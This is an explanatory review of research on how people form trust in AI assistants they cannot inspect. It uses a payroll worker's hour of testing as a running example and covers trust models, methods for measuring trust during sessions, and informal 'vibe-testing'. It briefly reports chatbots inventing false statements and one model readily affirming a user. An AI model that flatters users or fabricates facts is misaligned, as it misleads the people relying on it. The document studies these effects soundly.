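# How people come to trust an AI system they cannot inspect while trying it out

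## What it means to trust a system one cannot inspect

Researchers in psychology, human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) and human–computer interaction ask why people hand work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, when they hold back, and whether the system deserves their trust. Very few users can examine how a chatbot or similar tool arrives at its answers, so they judge it by trying it out. To learn how people form these judgments, researchers watch them use the tool and interview them.

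Suppose Ruth runs the payroll for a chain of bakeries. Her employer has bought an AI assistant that answers questions about wages, sick pay and holidays, and her manager gives her an hour to find out what it might be useful for. She starts with an overtime question she already knows the answer to, and the assistant answers correctly, in tidy paragraphs. She then asks about a baker who works three days one week and two the next. The answer looks plausible, and she doesn't check it. Near the end of the hour, the assistant quotes a sick-pay rate that she thinks is last year's. She decides to let it draft letters to staff, to use it for questions about rules but check its answers briefly, and not to use it for dismissals.

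Ruth spent the hour on hands-on testing, which means trying a system oneself, with set tasks or one's own, to decide what to use it for. The correct overtime answer, the tidy paragraphs and the outdated rate were cues, which are things a user notices and takes as signs of how trustworthy the system is. Her trust path is the order in which she noticed those cues, interpreted them and changed what she was willing to leave to the assistant.

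### Opacity, trust and trustworthiness

Ruth cannot examine or follow the assistant's inner workings, so she can judge only what goes in and what comes out. It makes little difference to her whether the vendor keeps the workings secret or would show them to her, since she could not understand them. The problem is older than AI. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic machinery, quotes a boiler operator who used to judge the boiler by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy once computer controls took these away. The operator missed familiar cues, not an explanation of the boiler. A chatbot's user has only the text and a few cues around it.

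Most researchers start from a definition of trust that comes from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Trust therefore requires something to be at stake, so Ruth doesn't need it to ask the assistant for a birthday rhyme. It also requires more than predictability. The paper gives the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news, and a chatbot that invented a legal citation every time would be just as predictable. The paper also argues that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Ruth's three decisions at the end of her hour each concern trusting the assistant to do something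 different.

This definition is hard to apply to machines because Mayer and colleagues restricted it to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with a will of its own. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Lee and See grant that automation has no intentions, but reply that its designers built it for a purpose and that people tend to credit a machine with motives as it takes on human features such as speech. That seems good enough for studying what users do, though it leaves open whether a machine can betray anybody. Lee and See also prefer to call trust an attitude rather than a willingness, but for someone watching a session, this difference matters less than the definitions' agreement that trust is not yet an action.

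Describing misplaced trust requires two more terms. Actual trustworthiness is the extent to which a system has the qualities that would justify trusting it for a given task. Perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of those qualities. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, add that even actual trustworthiness is relative to the person. A system's accuracy on a given set of data is the same for everyone, but whether it is high enough depends on the user. In medical diagnosis, a novice might reasonably accept 85% accuracy, while an expert who exceeds 85% unaided might require 95%. A system can also perform differently for two people who have the same standard. A skin-cancer classifier that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin meets a 90% standard for one patient and fails it for the other. Judging whether a participant's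 trust was warranted therefore requires specifying the task and the standard first.

Schlicker and colleagues describe perceived trustworthiness as a list of requirements on which the user has ticked some boxes, crossed out others and left the rest empty. Ruth has ticked overtime and crossed out current rates. She never checked the answer about irregular working weeks, so that box should be empty, but she may well have ticked it because the answer read well. An interviewer can easily miss the difference between a cross and an empty box, because two people can both say they don't much trust a system when one has seen it fail and the other has seen almost nothing of it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue for treating trust and distrust as separate constructs and measuring both.

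### When trust and reliance come apart

Reliance is acting on the system's output, and over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong. Reliance is a poor measure of trust, as two episodes from Ruth's later work show.

On payday, Ruth has twenty minutes left to send the bank the payment file and still needs a sick-pay figure. The assistant gives her one. She suspects it is out of date but has no time to check, so she enters it. If the figure is wrong, she has over-relied on a system she did not trust. Some weeks later she has to work out a dismissal payment. She has seen the assistant get such sums right and believes it would do so again, but she does this one by hand because a mistake could lead to a tribunal.

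Mayer and colleagues explain the second episode by proposing that a person takes a risk only if their trust exceeds the risk they perceive. Schlicker and colleagues develop this into two thresholds. The signs of trustworthiness a user has seen must reach the first before the user is willing to be vulnerable, and the second before the user acts. The first is lower for people who are trusting by disposition, and the second rises with the stakes. The dismissal payment fits this account well, because the signs Ruth had seen reached the first threshold but not the second. The payday figure fits less well, because she acted even though they had not reached the first. Schlicker and colleagues attribute such cases to circumstances like time pressure or the wish to conform, which produce behaviour that only looks trusting. Mayer and colleagues also note that people cooperate without trust when they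 have no alternative.

A log of accepted answers records reliance, so a study needs another way to measure trust. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an experiment in which members of the public worked through medical scenarios, had participants rate separately how far they had relied on each source of information and how far they trusted large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots). Questionnaires can also mix trust with related concepts. A widely used scale by Jian and colleagues from 2000 is meant to measure trust in automation, but Schlicker and colleagues observe that its items variously cover the system's integrity, trust in it and familiarity with it. People can trust a system that is completely unfamiliar to them, so a total over these items is hard to interpret.

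Calibrated trust is trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness for the task. Lee and See call the mismatches overtrust and distrust. They also ask how specific trust is, meaning whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Specificity matters a good deal with general-purpose assistants, because someone who gives an assistant seven out of ten for everything may be about right on average but wrong about every task. Schlicker and colleagues found researchers using "calibrated trust" to mean an accurate estimate of trustworthiness, trust in proportion to some property such as accuracy, or correct decisions to accept or reject an output. Interpreting a study that reports calibration therefore depends on knowing which of these it measured.

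### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature and reduced its many reasons for trusting a person to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is the truster's belief that the other person wants to do them good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary separately. Their example is a junior employee choosing a mentor. A mentor who is skilled and principled but has no attachment to the employee might use a confided mistake in whatever way helps the company most. A mentor who is fond of the employee but lacks skill might do real damage to the employee's career.

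Lee and See match ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order, with three grounds for trusting a machine: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the machine works, in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Integrity and process match only loosely, since an algorithm can suit a task without keeping to any principle, but both concern how a thing is done rather than the result.

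Opacity affects the three unequally. Ruth can observe performance, if only in the handful of answers she has time for. Process she has to infer, from the consistency of the answers or from whatever explanation the assistant offers, and purpose from the vendor's description and from what she supposes the vendor wants. Lee and See note that people draw such inferences from one ground to another all the time, and that trust resting on a single ground tends to be fragile. An hour of hands-on testing yields mostly performance, so one would expect the trust that comes out of it to be easily upset. (Theorists disagree about which ground comes first as trust develops.)

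Some recent evidence suggests that users judge the grounds for trust separately. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 American Reddit users an assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Those who saw three functions rated the assistant as more versatile, but the display had no reliable direct effect on the other ratings. People who found the assistant more humanlike also thought it more benevolent, even after the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed, but they did not reliably think it more able or more principled. Participants gave these ratings at the same time, so we cannot tell from the study which impression led to which. The results still give interviewers a reason to ask about each ground separately.

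### From cue to judgment in four steps

Schlicker and colleagues built their Trustworthiness Assessment Model to explain how users get from what a system is to what they think it is. They drew on psychological research into how people judge one another's personalities. People can't see extraversion directly, but they infer it, sometimes correctly, from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Users infer a system's trustworthiness from cues in the same way. Except by luck, the inference is accurate only if relevant cues exist, the cues are available to the user, the user detects them, and the user interprets and weights them properly. The first two conditions depend on the system and the people who supply it, and the last two depend on the user.

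To illustrate with one cue, suppose the rates Ruth needs change every April and each of the assistant's answers draws on a legal text with a date.

*Relevance* is how closely a cue tracks actual trustworthiness. The date of the legal text is highly relevant, because an answer that draws on a text from before last April will contain the old rate. If the vendor instead printed the date on which the assistant composed the answer, the cue would look reassuring but be irrelevant, because that date is always today's. Schlicker and colleagues also count a humanlike manner among cues of low relevance, since a designer can give it to any system, whatever the system can do. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which applied the model to a university's own chatbot and to ChatGPT, makes the same point about interface design and adds that such cues can produce unwarranted distrust as well as unwarranted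 trust.

*Availability* means that the user can access the cue. The vendor may know the date of the legal text but not show it anywhere, in which case Ruth has no way of finding out. Opacity does the most harm at this step. Research on explainable AI, which tries to produce understandable accounts of a system's decisions, can be seen as an attempt to fix this problem.

*Detection* fails if the date sits behind a small grey link and Ruth, with the phone ringing, never opens it. According to Schlicker and colleagues, detection depends on the user's attention, mood, time pressure and experience, and also on their own standards, because people look for evidence about what they care about. Someone who worries about privacy, for example, reads the terms of service that others accept unread. Ruth had no particular reason to look for dates until the incident with the stale sick-pay rate.

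*Utilisation*, the last step, is how the user interprets and weighs a cue. Ruth opens the link and finds a relevant cue, a date from two years ago, but wrongly takes it as a sign of settled law. Users can also give a cue the wrong weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people's judgments depended more on a few experiences of their own than on information from large-scale testing. A session of hands-on testing gives the user this kind of small, vivid sample.

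If all four steps go well, Ruth sees the old date, understands it, trusts the assistant less on current rates, and keeps the same opinion of its letters.

The model also distinguishes an accurate judgment from a justified one. If the vendor hides the dates and Ruth makes sensible use of everything else, her trust may be justified but wrong. Schlicker and colleagues warn against blaming users in that position for poor calibration, when the remedy is to make better cues available. Conversely, a user who trusts an assistant because of its attractive logo will be right whenever the assistant happens to be good. Researchers cannot distinguish this user from a careful one by comparing trust with accuracy alone. They also need to record which cues each user relied on.

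The model comes from *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, a conceptual paper that reports no new data. The paper acknowledges that users may be unable to state their standards or name the cues that influenced them, which is one reason why researchers have people think aloud during a session or keep a diary after it. Other studies have applied the model. For *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people who had used an LLM-based "virtual doctor". Reported trust ranged from none to complete, and many participants trusted it only on certain conditions. The interviewers attributed the differences to, among other things, people's standards, their own theories of how the system worked and how they found and used cues. These findings suggest that the model identifies things that matter to users. The study didn't test whether the model's four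 steps determine the accuracy of users' assessments, which would require an independent measure of how good the virtual doctor's advice was. There is also little research on how perceived trustworthiness leads to trust and then to behaviour, according to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences.

### How one person's judgment becomes another's cue

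Ruth tells Dev, who does payroll at a sister company, that the assistant is "fine for the rules". Dev has never opened the assistant, but Ruth's remark is already a cue about it. Schlicker and colleagues call this a secondary cue because it comes from someone else's assessment, whereas primary cues come from the system itself. Secondary cues can pass along a chain. For example, developers test a system and publish its accuracy, a certifier uses those figures to issue a label, a manager sees the label and buys the product, and employees hear the manager praise it. At each link, someone makes their own four-step judgment and passes on only the result.

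People can hardly manage without secondary cues, since few have the time or expertise to assess a system from scratch. But people tend to pass on a judgment without the standards behind it. When Ruth said the assistant was fine, she meant "fine if you glance at it afterwards", and she employs nobody under eighteen. Dev does employ people under eighteen, but he takes her to mean that the assistant is fine for him. Secondary cues can also mislead because the person giving them was badly informed, because a single accuracy figure left out everything else, or because somebody lied, as Volkswagen did about its emissions.

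People seem to give particular weight to what others have done with a system when its output is hard to judge. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed programmers who review proposed software changes, some written by people and some by AI. Reviewers started with lower confidence in the AI-written changes and looked for signs that an accountable person had supervised the work, which mattered more to them than the AI tool's reputation. Some also treated the same cue differently for human and AI contributors. For 82 respondents, a contributor's familiarity with that part of the software was a reason for initial trust only if the contributor was human, while for 19 it was a reason only if the contributor was an AI. Participants in the virtual-doctor interviews likewise cared a great deal about which third parties had helped develop and test the system. An interviewer should therefore find out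 what a participant has already heard, and from whom, before the participant types anything.

### The order in which cues arrive

A user like Ruth meets her cues in a rough order. She arrives with expectations, some of them secondhand, and runs her first tests against them. The answers give her an impression of how intelligent the system is. She is then influenced by its manner, especially how sure it sounds and how it explains itself, and by how readily it agrees with her. Sooner or later it makes errors, which she may or may not discover. Over weeks of use, she settles into checking its answers either more often or less often. This order comes from combining several studies that each cover only part of the process, and individual users depart from it. Some skip a stage, for example by starting with real work without testing the system first. Others return to an earlier stage, and a single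 bad error can lead someone who has used the system for months to test it with the overtime question again.

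## How to set up a session that records trust as it forms

To follow one user through this order, a researcher has to record the user's trust several times in a session, along with what the user saw just before each change. Few studies do this. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviewed the 128 most cited articles on the subject and found that 88 measured trust only once. A single measurement might show that Ruth ended her hour with moderate trust, but not whether she had felt that way all along or had trusted the assistant completely until she saw the outdated sick-pay rate.

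### A worked example

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2016), Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf measured trust repeatedly while 15 postgraduate students and university staff used AutoCoder, which helps researchers analyse interviews. These researchers "code" a transcript by giving each passage a short label for its content. AutoCoder learns from the labels a user assigns and then labels the remaining passages. One group saw explanations of its choices that pointed to words and punctuation in the passage, while the other group saw no explanations.

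Each participant began by labelling three passages by hand. Before AutoCoder had labelled anything, they responded to an alert by rating how far they trusted it "to assist me in coding the remaining segments", on a scale from 1 to 7. AutoCoder then labelled the rest, and participants accepted or corrected its labels. The alert reappeared at regular intervals, and participants answered questions about trust again in a questionnaire at the end. Sessions took about 60 to 90 minutes. Participants thought aloud throughout, and the researchers said little more than "okay" and "please continue".

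The paper follows four participants closely. The two who saw explanations started with low trust, and one would not trust AutoCoder "until I see results". Their trust peaked at the third rating, when AutoCoder seemed to be learning and was "really, really getting there", then fell back to its starting level as the labels seemed to get worse. The two without explanations also started with low trust, and it only declined. They complained more about not understanding how AutoCoder chose labels than about the labels being wrong.

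A final rating alone would have missed all this, and Holliday and colleagues argue that they would have concluded from it that explanations had no effect. Even comparing the first and last ratings would have shown no change for the two participants who saw explanations.

The evidence for the two patterns is thin. Holliday and colleagues describe the four participants as representative but chose them for having the most illuminating remarks. The explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall trust, although a study of 15 people can't rule out an effect. The instructions may also have contributed to the complaints, because they asked participants to say why they thought the system was doing what it did, and those without explanations had little information to answer with. The paper doesn't report how accurate AutoCoder was at each rating, so we can't tell whether the loss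 of trust was justified. The procedure is still a good model, and most of its weaknesses are avoidable.

### Choosing the system, the users and the tasks

Participants can use a live system or see answers that the researcher has prepared. A live system allows natural conversation, including unforeseen follow-up questions. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, had 302 people write an essay with help from a live language model. But with a live system, every participant sees different answers, and some may see no errors. Prepared answers let the researcher choose the errors and show everybody the same ones, but participants have to keep to a script. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, combined live conversation with control over errors by having a hidden observer alter participants' prompts on their way to a live model, so that it produced flaws when the observer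 wanted them.

Participants should be people who might use the system for the task. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021), a survey of the methods of 83 papers, recommends recording each participant's experience with both the task and the AI system. Someone who has had bad experiences with a system is more likely to overreact to an error that fits those experiences.

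Participants also need something to lose, since trust involves vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues found 12 studies with nothing at stake. Researchers can pay a bonus for correct decisions or impose a short wait after wrong ones. Imaginary stakes are cheaper but may not convince participants. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated its credibility at 1.5 out of 7.

The tasks should have answers that the researcher can check. In the essay study by Park and colleagues, trust averaged 6.0 out of 7 and rose by about 0.11 points per exchange, but nobody can tell whether that trust was warranted, because an essay has no single correct answer. Park and colleagues suspect that participants counted each fluent response as a success.

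Giving everyone the same tasks makes it easy to compare participants. Tasks that participants bring themselves show what they care about and how they would test a system without guidance. A session can include both, provided the participants' own tasks come first. Otherwise, the assigned tasks would teach them what the researcher thinks is worth asking.

### Rating trust before and during the session

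Participants should first rate their trust before they see any output. Otherwise, a researcher who sees high trust after ten minutes cannot tell whether the system inspired it or the participant arrived with it. Of the 55 studies with questionnaires that Vereschak and colleagues examined, 22 gave one only after the interaction, and five gave the same one before and after. The question should name a task, such as working out sick pay, because Ruth's trust in the assistant differs from task to task.

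A single question is quick enough to repeat, but Vereschak and colleagues doubt whether one number can capture something as complex as trust. It also can't separate trust from distrust. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale by Jian and colleagues on 1,485 people and found that its items measured trust and distrust separately. A sensible compromise is to repeat one short question during the session and give a longer questionnaire, with separate scores for trust and distrust, at the start and end. Another option is to have participants press a button whenever their trust changes. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) describes a robot experiment that used buttons this way, along with trust questions at set points. A button can catch a change between two ratings if the participant remembers to press it.

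Frequent ratings can disrupt the session. Park and colleagues asked participants for a rating before every new prompt and locked the essay until they gave one. Afterwards, 76.7% said the ratings had not affected how they used the model, while 19.2% said the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. People may not notice these effects, so the share affected could be higher. Asking after every second or third answer is less intrusive but makes it harder to tell which answer changed the rating.

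Park and colleagues calculated that a person's trust rating had to change by about two points on the seven-point scale before they could distinguish the change from measurement error. By that standard, trust ended higher for 47 of the 302 participants and lower for three. The ratings of another 21 changed by at least two points during the session and then returned, so a before-and-after comparison would have missed those changes.

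The scale also limits how much high ratings can rise. Park and colleagues report that trust rose mainly among people who began with less of it, but this is partly because anyone who starts at 6 cannot go up by two points. Questions about harder, more specific tasks should leave more room for ratings to change.

### Observing the session and replaying it afterwards

Ratings show when trust changed, but the researcher needs the participant's own words to find out why. Experiments comparing thinking aloud with working in silence have found that thinking aloud tends to slow people down but, on average, hardly changes how well they do a task, though there are exceptions for particular tasks. Asking people to explain or justify their thoughts does change their performance, usually for the better. For example, a participant who has to justify accepting an answer may well decide to check it. The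 researcher should therefore say "please keep talking" during the session and wait until afterward to ask why.

Some published advice does not make this distinction. The University of Oxford's *Test for trust and transparency*, a guidance page for staff, recommends think-aloud sessions and suggests asking users what they think the system considered when it showed a result. That question is useful in an interview afterwards, but asking it during a task prompts participants to look for reasons, which they can only guess at when the system is opaque.

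Alternatively, participants can work in silence and comment later on a recording or log of the session. This suits tasks where timing matters and writing tasks, where talking interferes with composing. However, people forget some of their earlier thoughts and make up others. A recording reminds them of what happened on the screen, but they still have to reconstruct what they thought about it. Park and colleagues used a written version of this method, in which participants looked through a timeline of their exchanges and explained each rating. They still suggest that future studies use interviews and thinking aloud to find out why the ratings changed.

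The two methods can also be combined, with the participant thinking aloud during short tasks and the interviewer later replaying the moments when the rating moved or the participant went quiet. Vereschak and colleagues recommend the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about events that strengthened or weakened trust. They also describe the UX (user experience) curve, in which participants draw a line showing how their experience rose and fell, then explain why it changed direction. Comparing that line with the logged ratings should show which episodes the participant has already forgotten or exaggerated.

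The published study should include the interview questions. Only five of the 29 interview papers in the survey gave examples, so readers of the other 24 cannot judge whether the questions were leading.

### Logging what the system did

A researcher can interpret a drop in trust only if they know what the system had just done. For each step of a session, CRiDiT, the testbed that Ding and colleagues built around a chatbot, logs an estimate of the system's trustworthiness and an estimate of the user's trust, both between 0 and 1. Fifteen people worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks, which produced 144 logged steps. Participants also accepted or rejected each answer, rated it and thought aloud.

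In one session on a legal task, the observer introduced a flaw, and the software lowered the system's score from 0.73 to 0.49 before the participant saw the flawed answer. The participant's trust score stayed at 0.88 in that row of the log and dropped to 0.65 in the next, after the participant had seen the answer. Someone reading only the first row could conclude that the participant still trusted the system after seeing it fail. Separate timestamps for the answer and the rating would prevent this misreading.

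Across all sessions, the trust score did not change after 16 of the 25 flaws. This is weak evidence that people overlook most errors, because the score is a poor measure of trust. About 85% of it came from whether participants accepted or rejected answers, which measures reliance. The rest came from ratings of reliability, predictability, the participant's self-confidence and the importance of the task, none of which is a direct rating of trust.

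The system's score has problems too. The observer judged how serious each flaw was, and the starting value of 0.925 came from the model's result on a general knowledge test. Participants' own starting scores averaged 0.658, so the software classed all 15 as trusting too little before anyone had typed anything. It displayed these scores and a message telling people in that category that they could rely on the system. Ding and colleagues acknowledge most of these faults and call for evidence about the task at hand instead of the general test score.

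A simpler log would be enough for most studies. Each row needs the AI's answer, when it appeared, whether it was correct, what the participant did with it, and any new rating or remark.

### When to add a diary

Some of the events that change trust happen after the session ends. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight people a browser extension that, over two weeks, asked them to rate their chatbot conversations. When a participant later opened an email that seemed related to a conversation, the extension showed the original exchange and asked for new ratings. Participants also kept a short daily diary.

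The extension captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust had changed in 40 of the 71, falling in 32. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then heard from one of them that the policy was no longer in force. A one-hour session would have recorded only the participant's initial confidence. Eight participants are too few to establish how often this happens, and most of the conversations were about homework. Answering the repeated questions also made one participant more aware of how readily the model affirmed things, and more critical of its feedback.

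A single session is better for studying first impressions because the researcher can see every cue. A diary can record the consequences of an answer and cover uses that are hard to stage, such as turning to a chatbot for emotional support. With enough time, a researcher can run the session first and then ask the same people to keep a diary for two weeks.

### How a researcher can create the trust being studied

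Asking about trust too early, or too pointedly, can change it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) describes a survey about the false statements that chatbots invent, in which 31% of respondents reported a significant loss of trust. Some of them had never heard of such statements before the survey showed them an example, so they probably lost trust while filling it in. A session still needs a first rating, so the researcher should keep the question short, place it among others (such as how hard the participant expects the tasks to be) and not mention errors. If the question changes trust anyway, participants tend to start checking answers right after a rating or to repeat the question's wording in their remarks. A few participants who give only a final rating can serve as a comparison.

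Endorsing the system is just as risky, and a facilitator can do it without praising the system. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, conducted 450 interviews in Bangalore and found that people were about 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they believed the interviewer had developed it. People preferred the interviewer's version even when the alternative was identical, and still did when the researchers had made it obviously worse. Whoever runs the session should therefore have no visible connection with the product.

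In some experiments, researchers deliberately describe a system as reliable so that all participants start with similar expectations. Vereschak and colleagues accept this in research on the causes of trust but warn that it can bias an evaluation of the system itself. Signs that participants have heard the researcher endorse the system are first ratings that cluster near the top of the scale, participants who repeat the researcher's adjectives, and people who praise the assistant while checking everything it tells them.

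A session without errors produces high, flat ratings and almost complete acceptance, whether participants judged each answer well or would have accepted anything. The Oxford guidance recommends showing deliberately flawed answers, and treats unhesitating acceptance of everything as a warning sign. But errors should not be too frequent, because Vereschak and colleagues report that a study is more likely to be about distrust when accuracy is below roughly 60 to 70%. Errors also should not come at the very beginning or end of the session, where they can affect ratings disproportionately.

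### A sample session plan

The plan below is for a 90-minute session with payroll staff like Ruth. Participants earn a small bonus for every correct figure they hand in. Two of the eight prepared answers are wrong. The fourth uses last year's sick-pay rate, which an experienced clerk may recognise, and the sixth contains an error they can find only by doing the calculation.

| Minutes | What the participant does | What the researcher does |
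|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Describes their job, their experience with chatbots and what they have heard about this one | Obtains consent, starts recording and introduces the assistant in one neutral sentence |
| 10–13 | Rates their trust in the assistant for sick pay, questions about rules and letters to staff | Shows no output yet |
| 13–18 | Practises thinking aloud while planning a train journey | Says only "please keep talking" |
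| 18–30 | Asks the live assistant their own questions, then repeats the ratings | Notes which answers the participant checks, and how |
| 30–60 | Accepts or corrects eight prepared answers, repeating the ratings after every second one | Logs each answer, decision, rating and remark with its time |
| 60–65 | Decides what they would leave to the assistant at work | Writes down the conditions they attach |
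| 65–83 | Looks back over the session | Replays selected moments and asks about them |
| 83–90 | Learns which prepared answers were wrong, and why the researcher included them | Corrects the figures, so that nobody takes them back to work |

The introduction can be as plain as "This assistant answers payroll questions, and we'd like to learn what you would and wouldn't use it for." In the interview, the researcher pauses the recording and asks questions that do not suggest an answer:

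- "What was going on here?"
- "What did you make of this answer?"
- "How did you decide what to do with it?"
- "You chose 6 here and 4 here. What happened in between?"
- "Your rating stayed the same here. What were you thinking about?"
- "What would you use it for tomorrow, and what would you rather do yourself?"

The interviewer should also ask about an unchanged rating, because participants who are asked only about changes soon learn to supply reasons for them. The interviewer should mention trust only after these questions, and should never ask "Did the mistake in the fourth answer lower your trust?" A participant who had missed the mistake would learn from that question both that it existed and what reply the interviewer expects.

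## What users expect and how they run their first tests

Ruth had expectations of the payroll assistant before she typed anything. Her employer had paid for it, so someone there presumably believed it worked, and she had probably used a chatbot before. Such expectations affect which questions people ask, how they interpret the answers and when they feel they have seen enough.

### What people bring to the first question

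Some people trust machines more readily than others. Researchers measure this with a short questionnaire, which is worth including in a test session but may explain little about trust during a single hour. What other people say about a system seems to matter more. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven people who build AI systems or manage such work, and seven whom AI-assisted decisions had affected, mostly as job applicants. One practitioner said that users' trust "is established before the system exists", while users and developers are designing it together. Another expected new users to trust a system if they heard that 90% of its 10,000 users found its feedback "very interesting", although interesting feedback can be inaccurate. Several of the affected people cared more about who had issued a system's certificate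 than about whether it had one.

Vereschak and colleagues conclude from these interviews that other people influence trust in AI more than a system's features do. They base this on what the 14 interviewees emphasised and did not measure the two influences against each other. None of the interviewees spoke as someone trying out a tool, so their remarks about users mostly reflect what practitioners believe about them.

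The way a system is introduced can change what people do with its output, even if it hardly changes how much they say they trust it. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students from computing courses a practice job interview over video. Some days later, each student reviewed an analysis of their own answers. The students believed the analysis came from an AI model, but the researchers had prepared it by hand. Half the students had read that a graduate student built the model from 150 interview transcripts and that its complexity was "Basic". The other half had read that Meta built an "Advanced" neural network and trained it on 63 million news articles. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing.

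The students rated six of their answers for conciseness and anxiety before they read the description, then rated them again when shown the supposed AI's scores. Those who had read the advanced description moved their ratings further towards the AI's and ended up closer to its scores. They also agreed more with its written advice and were more willing to apply it. Their trust ratings were not significantly higher (p = 0.27). General readiness to trust machines had no significant effect on any of the results.

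Chu and colleagues suggest that the description affected reliance but not trust. That may be right, but with only 21 people per group the study could have missed a modest difference in trust, and the trust ratings leaned in the same direction. The researchers made six comparisons, and after a standard correction for that number, only the two results based on students' ratings of their own answers remain significant. Those measures are the closest to behaviour, so the main finding is still fairly well supported. We can't tell whether the students responded to Meta's name, the type of model or the amount of data, because the two descriptions differed in all three.

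Technical language can also put people off. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries eight pairs of invented systems, such as an app that recommends restaurants and one that recommends investments. Respondents chose which system in each pair they would trust more and could explain why. They saw no output from the systems, so their roughly 3,000 written answers show how people reason from a description alone.

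Many respondents chose the system they would find more useful. Others drew on past experience, including one who trusted neither system in a pair because chatbots "frequently invent information". Inie also found four broader lines of reasoning. Some respondents wanted a person to stay in charge, and some wanted the system's users to have enough expertise to question it, which lawyers might have but jurors might not. Some were wary of anything called AI, often because of privacy or the harm an error could do. Others considered whether the problem was simple enough for a computer, and they disagreed. One doubted that a photo was enough to identify a skin condition, while another thought photos were a more accurate basis for diagnosis than recorded speech.

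Several respondents misunderstood the systems they were judging. Many preferred a self-driving bus to a self-driving truck because they assumed the bus would have a driver, although the description mentioned none. One person expected a system to be more accurate because they thought it didn't use neural networks, when the description had just called them "weighted networks". Inie deliberately gives no counts for the lines of reasoning, so we don't know how common each one is. The examples are still a good reason to ask participants what they think the system is and how it works before they see any output. They also show that a researcher can't predict whether an impressive description will raise or lower a given person's trust, which is another reason to introduce the system in one neutral sentence.

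### How high expectations start and how far they move

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) measured how well people expect an AI system to perform in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*. In January 2023, they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The third of participants who never learned the true scores expected the AI, on average, to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they had themselves, and another person to get 0.8 more.

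The remaining participants saw the true scores after every set of twelve questions. Kelly and colleagues had selected AI models and people of about equal accuracy, so estimates for the two should have ended up about equal. Participants adjusted their estimates mostly in the first four to six sets (48 to 72 questions) and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, those paired with a high-scoring partner still rated the AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person. Ruth, by contrast, saw a handful of answers and had to judge them herself.

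Participants also expected the AI to be about equally good at everything, but its scores varied between topics roughly as much as people's did. When a low-scoring AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including two in which they had underestimated it. Users today are right to expect a current model to beat most people at such trivia. The assumption of even ability is more likely to mislead them, because an assistant can name every capital city and still give last year's sick-pay rate.

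People also tend to assume that a model will choose much as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were closer to people's actual choices than to GPT-4o's.

Somebody who makes both assumptions will probably test an assistant the way they would test a new colleague, by asking a few questions that any competent person should get right. High expectations may also lead people to rely on a system before they have tested it. This would fit an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which participants relied heavily on the system from the first trial.

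### The tests people choose

Ruth's overtime question was a known-answer question, meaning one that a user asks because they already know the answer. The user can see immediately whether the system was right. This works only if the question has a right answer, since a question of opinion just shows whether the system agrees with the user.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people informally test language models, a practice often called "vibe-testing". They surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media. Almost half described themselves as AI experts, almost all the others had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools daily. Most respondents (82%) had vibe-tested a model. The table gives the share of respondents who typically used each kind of test, and what a good result would and would not show.

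| Test | Share | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying tasks from their own work | 74% | The system can produce something usable for a real task | Whether the answer is right, if the user can't check it |
| Comparing answers from different models | 65% | Which answer the user prefers, and where the models disagree | Whether the models share a mistake |
| Checking tone, style or personality | 49% | Whether the user would like working with it | Whether it is accurate |
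| Giving vague instructions | 45% | How well it guesses what the user meant, or asks | How well it handles a demanding, precise request |
| Using a small personal set of test prompts | 39% | How a new model compares with earlier ones | Anything the set doesn't cover |
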